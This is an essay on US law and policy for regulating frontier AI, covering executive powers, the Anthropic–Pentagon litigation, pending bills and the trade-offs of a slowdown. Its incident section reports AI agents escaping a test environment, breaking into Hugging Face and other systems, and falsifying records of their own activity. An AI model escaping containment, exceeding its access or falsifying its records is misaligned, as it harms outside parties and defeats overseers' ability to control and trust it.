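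If a resignation like Coxon's is twice as likely when the danger is real, it raises the same reader's estimate that the danger is real from 48% to 65%. In this example, the resignation of one employee who gives up money raises the estimate more than a request for rules from a company that might profit from them. Robinson's resignation should add less than Coxon's because the two are not independent, and a second essay by Amodei should add less than his first.

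### Why danger does not settle who should regulate

People who are persuaded that the danger is real still disagree about who should deal with it. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks Trump is a fool to say that no regulation is needed, but he does not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Nick Rowley, the lead lawyer in the antitrust case, says AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between the companies control its safety, and he has gone to court to stop them from coordinating. One of the Chamber's antitrust experts also distrusts the developers' incentives and wants rules that apply before any harm occurs.

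Developers know their models well, so they are worth listening to about what the models can do, but this gives them no special authority on whether Congress, a court, an independent agency or the White House should have the power to stop a training run. The case for the executive branch depends on what the law allows it to do and whether it has the staff to do it well, and Amodei's fear is not evidence about either.

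## What the executive branch can order without a new law

Trump wrote in September that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over the AI companies, but he named no statute. Several statutes let officials demand information from a frontier developer, restrict what it sends abroad, stop buying its products and punish some kinds of misconduct. None clearly lets them keep a new model from American customers.

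### Why a president's signature is not enough

Only a statute can create an offence. If a president signed an executive order forbidding anyone to train a large model without a federal licence, a company that trained one anyway would commit no offence, though an official who refused to carry out the order could be fired.

The leading case is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The owners sued, and the Supreme Court ruled for them 6–3 because neither a statute nor the Constitution gave Truman the power. Judges now rely most on a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson. He argued that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has said nothing, and weakest when the president defies what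 Congress has decided. Truman's order fell into the weakest category because in 1947 Congress had considered a power to seize factories in labour disputes and left it out of the law.

Congress has not legislated on AI licences, so a president could argue that this leaves some room to act in an emergency. But the Supreme Court ruled against Truman's seizure of the steel mills even though he acted during the Korean War and faced a possible steel shortage.

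### The Defense Production Act

Government lawyers have relied more than once on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 so that the military could get materials ahead of civilian buyers. Congress has since widened the act's definition of "national defense" to include protecting critical infrastructure. Most of the act's powers expire unless Congress renews them, which it has done dozens of times.

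#### Demanding information

Biden's 2023 order relied on the Defense Production Act's section on information, which lets the president require reports from "any person" when they are needed to administer the act. The Commerce Department had long used this section to survey industries that supply the military. Biden's officials used it to require ongoing reports on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report.

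Critics objected that the power to survey defence suppliers does not extend to supervising a civilian industry. The act's wording favours Biden because it covers anyone. But the reports must serve the act's purposes, and regular reports on safety tests look more like supervision than a survey. No court ruled on the question before Trump revoked the order.

A president could restore the duty with another order, and it is probably the firmest basis in existing law for a binding rule on frontier developers. The section also mentions inspecting premises, so a president might try to use it to send government examiners into a laboratory. Wilful refusal carries a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. The fine is too small to deter a frontier developer, though the prison term might worry its executives.

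#### Compelling supply

The act also lets the president require a company to accept a government order and fill it before its other orders. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use this power to make Anthropic supply its Claude models without restrictions on their use. He never did, so no judge has decided whether the act would have allowed it. Under the Commerce Department's regulations, a company may refuse an order if the buyer won't accept the company's regular terms of sale, or if the company doesn't supply the item. Anthropic could have argued that it had never sold an unrestricted Claude.

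This power lets the president make companies sell things, but to delay a model he would need to stop a company from selling it. The act also lets him allocate materials, services and facilities. But to control how a material is distributed in the civilian market, he must find that it is scarce and essential to defence, and that the military cannot otherwise get enough without seriously disrupting that market. Advanced chips might qualify, but access to a finished model is much less scarce because its developer can copy the model.

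#### Protecting an agreement from antitrust suits

One neglected part of the act is relevant to the waiver that Amodei requested in September. If the president finds a direct threat to national defence, officials can sponsor a voluntary agreement among competitors, provided the attorney general first finds that no arrangement less harmful to competition would work. Companies that follow the agreement have a defence against antitrust suits. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this procedure in 2020 so that medical suppliers could coordinate during the pandemic. Nobody has used it to coordinate the pace of AI development, and a court might doubt that slowing down a civilian product serves national defence. But the administration could at least offer the companies this protection without waiting for Congress.

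### Export controls and emergency economic powers

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require a licence before a company sends certain goods, software or technology abroad. In January 2025, under Biden, the department extended this requirement to model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The rule covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Trump administration dropped it in May, before companies had to comply, but the department can still write such a rule.

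Officials can use export controls quickly. In April 2025 the Commerce Department told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China, with no public hearing or comment period. Companies also have trouble challenging these decisions, because Congress exempted export controls from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people usually use to sue agencies. Companies are left mainly with claims that officials violated the Constitution or exceeded their powers under the export-control statute.

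Export controls largely do not cover domestic business. A company that trains a model in Texas and sells access to it in Ohio has not exported anything. Officials can restrict what the company shows to foreign employees in the United States, but this is a clumsy way to make a model safer and could seriously disrupt the company's work. The rules also generally exclude material that anyone can freely obtain, so they mostly do not apply to a developer that publishes its weights for download.

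The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 has a similar limit. To use it, a president must declare an emergency over a threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad, and may then block dealings in property in which a foreigner has an interest. Presidents mainly use it for sanctions. A president could perhaps invoke it against Chinese theft of model weights, but the act is poorly suited to an American model that escapes from an American laboratory.

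Trump also used this act to impose tariffs. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the power to "regulate" imports does not include the power to tax them. The ruling did not affect the power to block transactions, so a president could still forbid a sale to a foreign buyer. Congress has also exempted "informational materials" from the act, and in 2020 federal judges relied partly on that exemption to stop Trump from banning TikTok. An AI company could argue that a chatbot's answers are informational materials too.

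### Federal purchasing

The government can choose what it buys and on what terms. In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that they judged truthful and ideologically neutral. A president could likewise require any company that wants federal contracts to accept embedded evaluators.

Courts have limited the terms presidents can attach to federal contracts. The Procurement Act of 1949 lets presidents set purchasing policies that make government more economical and efficient, but several appeals courts refused to let Biden use it to require contractors' employees to be vaccinated. A company can also avoid such terms by giving up federal business. The Defense Department's 2025 agreement with Anthropic was worth up to $200 million over two years, about 0.25% of what Anthropic raised in its share offering this November.

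#### The Defense Department and Anthropic

Hegseth tried to make the consequences of refusing much worse. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts the history in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In the autumn of 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions on military use of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of them but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", which it thought Claude could not yet carry out reliably.

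On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept "all lawful uses". If he refused, the department would label Anthropic a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to comply. Judge Rita Lin later pointed out that these threats contradict each other, since one treats the company as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

Amodei refused. On February 27 Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even for unrelated work. On March 3 he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes. Days later the department ordered its staff to remove Claude from its systems within 180 days.

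Both statutes let the department exclude a risky supplier from sensitive systems, but Congress worded them differently and assigned legal challenges to different courts. Anthropic therefore filed two cases on March 9, and the courts have reached opposite results.

In California, Lin issued a temporary block on March 26 (*Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California) and a permanent one on August 27. The statute in her case defines the risk as one that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. Lin held that this meant covert acts, not an open argument about contract terms. Anthropic had also given evidence that it cannot reach or alter Claude once the military has installed it, and the government did not rebut this. The government's entire explanation was a four-page memorandum written after Trump and Hegseth had announced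 their decisions. Lin concluded that they had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising them, and that they had not given it a chance to respond.

The government's lawyers conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on contractors' other dealings with Anthropic. The concession matters to any company that depends on larger ones, because the ban could have covered Anthropic's suppliers of computing power as well as its customers. Anthropic lost one argument, that Trump had exceeded the president's own powers. MeriTalk reported that Lin also left the department free to choose another AI supplier by lawful means.

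The other statute is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers acts by "any person". On September 25 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the designation under this statute 2–1. The majority took "manipulate" to mean only operating or controlling something skilfully, so it considered "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson objected that a supplier could now become a security risk by enforcing a contract term that the department thinks unreasonable. Both passages appear in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court.

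The second designation therefore remains in force. On October 13 Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The judges had not decided by November 20. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* that they would probably agree to rehear the case, because the full court had overturned rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

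The department never claimed in this dispute that it could stop Anthropic from releasing a model to the public, and it was trying to remove a developer's safety restrictions rather than add any. If the D.C. Circuit's ruling survives, a later administration could use the same reading against a supplier whose terms it thinks are too loose, but only for purchases by the government and its contractors.

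### The Federal Trade Commission and criminal law

The FTC can enforce its general ban on unfair or deceptive practices even against a company with no government contract or foreign connection. A practice is deceptive if it misleads consumers about something that matters to their decisions. It is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. The FTC would have a strong case against a developer that advertised safety tests it never ran. It would have a harder case against one that honestly disclosed a serious risk and released the model anyway, because it would have to prove unfairness.

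The FTC is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. It opened the inquiry in the summer and confirmed it on September 30, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026). The Associated Press noted in *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) that the companies had recently disclosed break-ins by their agents. In mid-October the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Capelouto and Gold (2026) reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* that the inquiry also extends to METR. METR may be included only as a source of evidence, since it has examined Anthropic's internal data.

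The FTC has accused neither company of breaking the law. It usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of its general ban, but it can obtain an order against the company and then fine it for breaching that order. Such orders can be severe. In 2021 the photo app Everalbum settled a case by agreeing to delete facial recognition models built with its users' photos. The FTC can also write general rules against unfair practices, but Congress made the procedure so slow that a rule on frontier AI would probably take years.

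Criminal law is weaker than Trump implied, at least against developers. In his June order, he told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting AI-assisted hacking, including hacking by AI agents, under existing statutes, according to Greenberg Traurig's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026). The main federal hacking law punishes people who *intentionally* enter a computer without permission. That covers a criminal who sends an agent to break into a bank's computers, but probably not a laboratory whose agent escapes from a test, however careless the laboratory was.

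### How judges treat new uses of old statutes

None of these statutes mentions frontier AI, so a president would be asking judges to accept a new use of an old law. The Supreme Court has become less willing to accept such uses. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), it applied the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency to have clear authorisation from Congress before it decides a matter of vast economic and political significance. A licensing system for frontier AI would almost certainly qualify, given how much money the companies have raised and how much of the economy uses their models.

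It is less clear that the doctrine applies to national security. In the tariff case, only three of the six justices in the majority relied on it. The other three reached the same result through an ordinary reading of the statute, and the leading dissent argued that the doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs. A delay would have a better chance in court if the president presented it as a defence measure rather than as consumer protection.

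For forty years, judges generally accepted an agency's interpretation of an unclear statute if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges now decide the best reading for themselves. They still defer to officials on facts and predictions, especially about security. In the Anthropic case, the D.C. Circuit interpreted "manipulate" for itself but deferred to the Defense Department on how dangerous it was to keep using Claude.

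The First Amendment also limits what the executive branch can do, even when a statute allows the action. Officials may not punish a company for its opinions, which is why Anthropic won in California. It is less clear whether releasing a model is speech. Some courts have treated computer code as speech in cases about encryption. In 2025, at an early stage of a case about a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as speech. If releasing a model is speech, an order to delay it is a prior restraint, which courts almost never permit. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to let the Nixon administration stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers. But in 1979 a federal judge temporarily stopped a magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, in a case where the government could rely on a statute on nuclear secrets.

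### Could a president delay a release by 60 days?

Suppose a laboratory plans to release a model next Monday, and the president orders it to wait 60 days so that government testers can examine it. Trump ruled out mandatory licensing or preclearance in his June order, so he would first have to amend that order, which requires only his signature. Finding a statute that authorizes the delay would be harder.

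To delay a model's release, government lawyers would probably try to use the Defense Production Act. They could place a priority order for 60 days of testing and require the laboratory to fill it before serving anyone else. But a laboratory can give testers access and sell to the public at the same time, so the order alone wouldn't delay the release. The lawyers would have to argue that the power to allocate "services and facilities" includes a power to withhold a service from everyone. That would reverse the Act's purpose, which is to get goods and services to the military sooner.

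Export controls would give the president a firmer legal basis for a narrower order. The Commerce Department could require the laboratory to get a licence before sending the model's weights to data centres abroad, and could take 60 days to consider the application. American customers would still get the model on Monday, unless the laboratory chose to wait and release it everywhere at once.

The FTC would need a judge's approval to delay a model's release. It can ask a federal court to stop a company that is about to break the law, and could argue that the model is likely to cause substantial injury. It would need evidence, such as a test in which the model had attacked a hospital's network. Anthropic's October draft bill would have required much the same of the Commerce Department, so the FTC already has a version of the procedure in that bill, although nobody has used it on a frontier model.

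If the president used the Defense Production Act to delay a model's release, the laboratory would probably sue the commerce secretary, because courts avoid giving orders to a president directly. The laboratory would argue that no statute authorises the delay, that the delay restrains speech, and that the government gave it no hearing. It would probably win against an order covering every new model. The outcome would be less certain if the order covered one model and was backed by classified evidence of an imminent attack.

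The laboratory might still lose the 60 days before a court ruled. The Supreme Court decided the steel case extraordinarily fast, 55 days after Truman seized the mills. Lin blocked the measures against Anthropic 17 days after the company sued, but the D.C. Circuit took 30 days to refuse Anthropic temporary relief and another 170 to rule. In its refusal, quoted in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference with the military during a conflict. A judge who reasoned that way about a 60-day delay would let it run in full. A president can therefore get a short delay from a probably unlawful order, but could not build a lasting system of regulation on such orders.

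### What Congress would add

Members of Congress have made three main proposals on frontier AI, and none had become law by early December. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July with four colleagues from both parties (Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). That version would have required independent audits and transparency reports from large developers (Washington Examiner, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*), but Trahan has since revised it. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, wrote the MONITOR Act. The third proposal, the SAFE AI Act, is a discussion draft with one Republican backer.

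*The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the newsletter Transformer, compares the current versions of three bills. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Unlike Anthropic's October draft, they would also leave stronger state laws in force. They differ in what other powers the regulator would have and when it could use them.

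| Proposal | Main difference in powers | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as revised | The government could block a dangerous model, but the bill sets no binding federal safety standards | In the July text, a company counts as a frontier developer once it starts training a model above 10^26 operations |
| MONITOR Act | A company would need approval to release an advanced model | Before release |
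| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators would work inside the companies, and the government could limit how fast capabilities grow | Most measures would take 18 months to start |

The July definition, from the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) by Rep. Trahan's office, would bring developers under the law before they had a product to sell, which no consumer protection law does as clearly.

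Under the revised FRONTIER Act, a developer might not know in advance what would get its model blocked, and a blocked developer could more easily persuade a judge that the decision was arbitrary. The MONITOR Act avoids the 60-day problem because a model would have to wait for approval, which makes the size of the regulator's staff very important. The SAFE AI Act is closest to what Amodei proposed in November, but its sponsors would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which may go further than the fault-based liability he prefers.

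Any of the three would put the president in the strongest of Jackson's positions, acting with the authority of Congress. A clear power to block models would also answer most objections under the major questions doctrine, because judges would no longer have to decide whether a law about steel and aircraft covers software. Companies could still sue on free speech grounds or claim that a particular decision was unfair or lacked evidence.

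The SAFE AI Act's weak point is its timing. If it became law in March 2027, most of its measures would not start until September 2028, and until then the president would have only the older statutes. Amodei expects that AI agents could become capable of taking over the internet at least a year before the measures start.

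## The arguments for and against executive regulation, whoever asks for it

If Congress passed one of these bills, the president would have the legal power to stop a frontier model. In 2025, people relied mostly on forecasts when they argued about whether a president should have that power. Since then, AI agents have broken into the systems of organisations unconnected to the companies running the agents, and government testers have measured how well the newest models can attack a network.

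### The incidents and attacks of 2026

In July, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* puts the number of agents at about 1,200. About 700 of them took part in the attack, and some falsified records of their own activity. OpenAI did not intend to release the model mainly responsible. Amodei conceded in September that the incident hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage, but he thought a more capable, equally misaligned swarm could have caused a catastrophe.

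OpenAI's agents had caused trouble before. In May they flooded RubyGems, a public software registry, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' login details. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) lists other cases from the summer. The agents took over a German software wiki and used it as a message board, collected data from the US Census Bureau and reposted data from the Securities and Exchange Commission. In Australia they got into a non-public Medicare statistics portal and a state government's parks app. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of such activity.

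The models were also getting better at carrying out cyberattacks when told to. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack, designed by the UK's AI Security Institute, on a small, weakly defended company network. The institute then built harder networks, and on December 1 it announced that two OpenAI models had broken into the hardest one in every completed run (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). That network had stronger security and no planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, never broke in. GPT-6.2 Astra took just over five hours, without human help, according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

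The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The result is therefore better evidence of what a thief with a copy of the model could do to a company that isn't watching than of what an ordinary subscriber could do. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre still told organisations to reassess their resilience, according to Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

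Criminals are already using AI models less capable than the best ones. On November 24 the same agency reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of break-ins in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, and Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) linked many of them to AI. The British agency thought the attacks were faster and cheaper than before but not a new kind of attack, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. The attackers used cheap open models or illicitly resold access. Requiring approval before the newest models are released would therefore have stopped few of this autumn's attacks, though it might delay criminals' access to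 something like GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Harm to people who never accepted the risk

Neither Hugging Face nor the Australian government agreed to take part in OpenAI's tests. Economists have long argued for regulation in such cases, because a company will take too much risk if it keeps the profit while strangers bear the loss.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that releasing a model a month early would earn its developer $300 million and carry a one in 1,000 chance of an accident that costs other people $500 billion. The expected damage is $500 million, so the early release does more harm than good. A developer that had to pay for all the damage would wait. But a developer worth $100 billion can lose at most that much, so its expected loss is $100 million, and it gains $200 million on average by releasing early. Amodei's fear of a swarm that takes over the internet involves damage on this scale,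 hundreds of billions of dollars.

Sacks's alternative is to let injured people sue. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell explains when that is better than inspecting in advance. The case for liability is stronger when companies know more than officials about how to reduce a risk. Liability also saves administrative work because courts act only after an injury. Regulation has the advantage when the harm could exceed what the company can pay, or when victims might never bring a successful suit.

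Frontier developers know more than officials, which favours liability. Liability would save little in administrative costs, since an agency would supervise only five or six companies. Shavell's other two considerations favour regulation for the largest accidents, because no developer could pay for a trillion-dollar disaster and a hospital may never learn which model was used to attack it. For a smaller injury with an obvious cause, such as bad medical advice from a chatbot, Sacks is probably right that a lawsuit is enough.

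### What only the developer can see

The public knows about the Hugging Face attack largely because the companies chose to discuss it. OpenAI also reported it to the European AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules on AI models, but LawAI doubts that European law clearly required the report. The EU defines a "serious incident" by outcomes such as death, disrupted critical infrastructure or serious harm to property, and "property" seems to mean physical objects. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches but are not binding. OpenAI did not report the RubyGems incident to the office and has not said whether it reported the Australian one.

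California's law, SB 53, has a larger gap. Three of the four kinds of incident that developers must report involve physical harm that has already happened. If an agent escapes and attacks another company without injuring anyone, the developer often has no duty to tell the state. The law also covers only incidents with models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and public data doesn't show whether OpenAI's internal model was. When a report is due, a short description is enough, and the state's emergency office cannot use the law to demand a technical investigation.

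Private evaluators such as METR can inspect a company without a law, but only while the company allows it. A stronger objection to compulsory reports is that they may discourage companies from looking for problems, since a company cannot report a problem it hasn't noticed. LawAI suggests requiring companies to maintain reasonable detection procedures and, for Europe, protecting companies that report from penalties.

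American aviation has used a version of that protection since 1976. Pilots send confidential accounts of their mistakes to NASA, and the FAA usually waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it promptly. The arrangement works partly because pilots report to an agency that does not punish them. An AI reporting system could copy this, and it would not have to be under the president's control.

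### Secret intelligence and speed

The first argument for regulation by the executive in particular is that it has information no one else has. Intelligence agencies may learn that foreign spies are inside an AI lab's network, or that a terrorist group is seeking help with a pathogen, long before the lab does. An official who knew this could see a reason to delay a model that had passed every public test.

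A regulator doesn't need to be part of the White House to have access to secrets. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Congress set up as an independent commission, uses classified assessments of possible attackers to decide what nuclear plants must be able to withstand. The government can also warn a developer about spies without regulating it. And secrecy makes mistakes and political pressure harder to detect. In *Pulling Reports, Playing Politics* (Stabile 2026), a terrorism researcher criticised the CIA for retracting several intelligence reports, at least one of which he thought was sound, and saw the retractions as part of an effort to politicise intelligence. Outsiders could not make that kind of criticism if officials blocked a model because of a classified report.

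A stronger argument for executive regulation is that Congress moves too slowly. In June, Anthropic's chief executive compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. Between OpenAI's July release and December, its models went from no successes on the British test to success in every completed run. Congress rarely passes a major law that quickly. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, published three days after the September essay, Leicht and Singer (2026) judged that Congress was unlikely to act in time.

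But the executive branch is fast only at some things. A president can sign an order in an afternoon, and an agency can ban a dangerous product within days if a statute allows it. Writing a general rule often takes more than a year, because the agency has to propose it, collect comments and answer them. Biden's officials never finished their quarterly reporting rule. So the need for speed justifies giving officials an emergency power, but it is a weak argument for having them set standards.

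### The cost of delay

Amodei wants to slow AI down, but he also gives a reason not to. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and he believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, people will die because a slowdown delayed those cures.

Delaying advanced AI could result in many deaths. Lifland and his colleagues estimated the effect of a 60-to-90-day waiting period, assuming that it began in January 2027 and covered every improvement to a model. In their median forecast, it would delay AI that can do nearly all office work by about three and a half to five months. Roughly 60 million people die each year, or 5 million a month. If such an AI eventually prevented a tenth of those deaths, a four-month delay would result in about 2 million more deaths.

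The same arithmetic can justify the delay. With about 8 billion people alive, a rule that led to 2 million deaths would still save lives on average if it lowered the risk of human extinction by more than one in 4,000. Someone who thinks the danger is real could easily believe that four extra months would do that, unless they expected the months to produce only paperwork. Amodei wrote of needing "an extra year or two" for research on alignment, and the waiting period he suggests would provide much less time.

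Two considerations make the harm from delay look smaller. Hospitals and laboratories could go on using existing models, since limits on developing AI need not restrict its use. Recklessness also causes delays. Parrack points out that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already set OpenAI back by weeks or months. But the argument about delay is much stronger against rules that would leave finished models waiting in a queue, because patients and scientists would lose time while nobody was making the models any safer.

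### Whether officials know enough

Even the best government testers have had trouble keeping up. AFP's report on the December results, carried by Geo News, said the speed of progress had caught Britain's AI Security Institute off guard. In August the institute made the same kind of mistake as the companies it tests, when AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations took sustained action against real people outside the test. It paused its riskiest evaluations and resumed most of its work in late September. By then, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it had restricted the agents' internet access, begun to monitor tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designed them.

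Nobody else has this knowledge either. OpenAI did not expect its agents to attack Hugging Face. Leicht and Singer note that the industry has no agreed standard for a properly paced company. Such a standard might limit what models can do, or how a company divides its computing power between research and customers. Lifland thinks the science of risk assessment is so poor that decisions to block a model will involve contested judgements however carefully Congress designs the process. He would still give the government the power to block models, because he trusts the companies even less to weigh their profits against the public's safety.

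Rules differ in how much officials have to know to enforce them. A duty to report break-ins only requires them to recognise a break-in. Lifland would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research than set a limit based on what models can do. Inspectors could check such a cap partly by counting chips and reading logs. Deciding that a model is too dangerous to release requires the most knowledge, more than anyone has today. This is a good reason to begin with reports and inspections, but it does little to justify having no rules, because officials who never see inside the companies will not learn much about them.

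The British institute also shows that a well-funded public laboratory can find out how capable new models are and make its findings public. Its American counterpart has far less money and no longer publishes its research.

### Would a slowdown help China?

Trump wants to keep the American lead over China in AI and, according to Superville and Tang, thinks winning would help to deal with AI's risks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China pulled away on AI "then nothing else would matter", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026). Leavy agreed with Trump's instinct in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (2026).

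Sacks's version of the race is more about customers. The AI Action Plan, which he co-signed, treats it as a contest to have the largest AI ecosystem. On this view, the United States could have the best model and still lose if compliance costs drove businesses to Chinese open models. Limits on frontier research would therefore matter less than in Trump's version, and a complicated approval process for ordinary products would matter more.

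Amodei accepts much of this argument. Early in 2026, he wrote that if companies in democracies slowed down, authoritarian countries would keep going. He now thinks democracies can slow down, but by no more than their lead. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes him agreeing with Bessent that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world".

#### How large the lead is

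The American lead over China in AI research is small. Parrack estimates it at a few months, and Anthropic wrote in a 2026 policy paper that Chinese laboratories are "not far behind" in model intelligence. In early 2025 Amodei told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, that three to five American companies, and now one Chinese company, could build a model at or near the frontier.

In Lifland's model, the waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, which a four-month lead would cover. The longer delay to the automation of office work could use up that whole lead. Lifland wants a slowdown of many years, which no plausible lead would cover, so he thinks the United States probably needs an agreement with China.

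The lead in computing power is much larger, at about nine to one by Parrack's estimate. A policy paper that The Decoder described cites a forecast that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, would supply only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. More chips don't speed up research in proportion, because researchers can run only some of their experiments at the same time. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, and that this might make its research 1.9 times as fast.

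He argues that the United States could therefore slow down and still keep pace. If the United States has nine units of computing power to China's one, and China uses half its unit for research, the United States could match that half and have 8.5 units left for everything else, 17 times what China would have left. This also answers Sacks, because the remaining chips could serve customers worldwide.

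But national totals can mislead. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, an older CSIS paper, argued that China had enough chips to match the largest American training runs of the time, about 100,000 chips each, if it put them in one place. It predicted that by 2030 a frontier model would need millions of chips, which China would find much harder to gather. Chinese companies also get computing power through smuggling and foreign data centres. And a research lead gives little advantage if a spy can copy the model. Parrack accepts this, and thinks the United States should use a slowdown to improve the laboratories' security. Export controls would have to hold throughout the slowdown. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to chips and chipmaking tools the most important factor the United States can control.

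The argument that regulation would make the US lose the AI race to China is weakest against light rules. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimated that concrete safety demands would change the race by perhaps 1% or 2%, compared with a tenfold US advantage in computing power. That seems about right for rules requiring published frameworks and incident reports, but the estimate does not cover a ban on using new models for research.

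Bauschard doubts that "the lead" is a single thing. One country might have better hacking tools and the other better robots, and he thinks an advantage matters only if it lets one side do something the other cannot counter. He also warns that a very large American lead might frighten Beijing into acting against Taiwan or American companies before the lead became permanent. If that is a serious possibility, racing is dangerous even on national security grounds alone.

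#### China's own rules

China already regulates its AI companies more tightly than the United States does. Since August 2023, companies have generally had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering chatbots to the Chinese public. The assessments deal largely with political content, so they are not a model for American safety rules. But Chinese developers came within months of the frontier while complying with them, which counts against the idea that any approval process would make a country fall behind in AI.

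China's foreign ministry first responded to Amodei's September essay by calling such talk "fearmongering". Leicht and Singer think Beijing's position may change as Chinese companies see dangerous behaviour in their own models. On November 3, China's economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). The same month, the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published an essay warning that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival.

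None of this commits a Chinese lab to slow down. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic, said in September that a mutual slowdown should be easy to arrange. That seems too optimistic, because neither country can reliably check what the other is training. If a deal is possible, though, the president would have to make it, because no state government or court can negotiate limits on AI with Xi Jinping. The danger from China is therefore also an argument for executive power, at least over diplomacy and chip exports.

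### Rewarding friends and punishing critics

The objection specific to executive regulation is that a president might use the power to approve models to punish some companies and favor others. The leading American companies are so closely matched that an official could hurt one of them just by asking for another round of tests. The official could help a favored company by reviewing its application quickly. Neither decision would leave much evidence of its motive, since a slow review looks the same whether the reason is caution or spite.

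Presidents have considered using regulatory power against their critics before. In 1972 Richard Nixon was recorded telling aides that the *Washington Post*, which was investigating Watergate, would have "damnable, damnable problems" renewing its television licences. Challengers, some with ties to Nixon, soon applied to take over the company's stations in Florida. The company kept the stations, but its share price fell while the challenges were pending.

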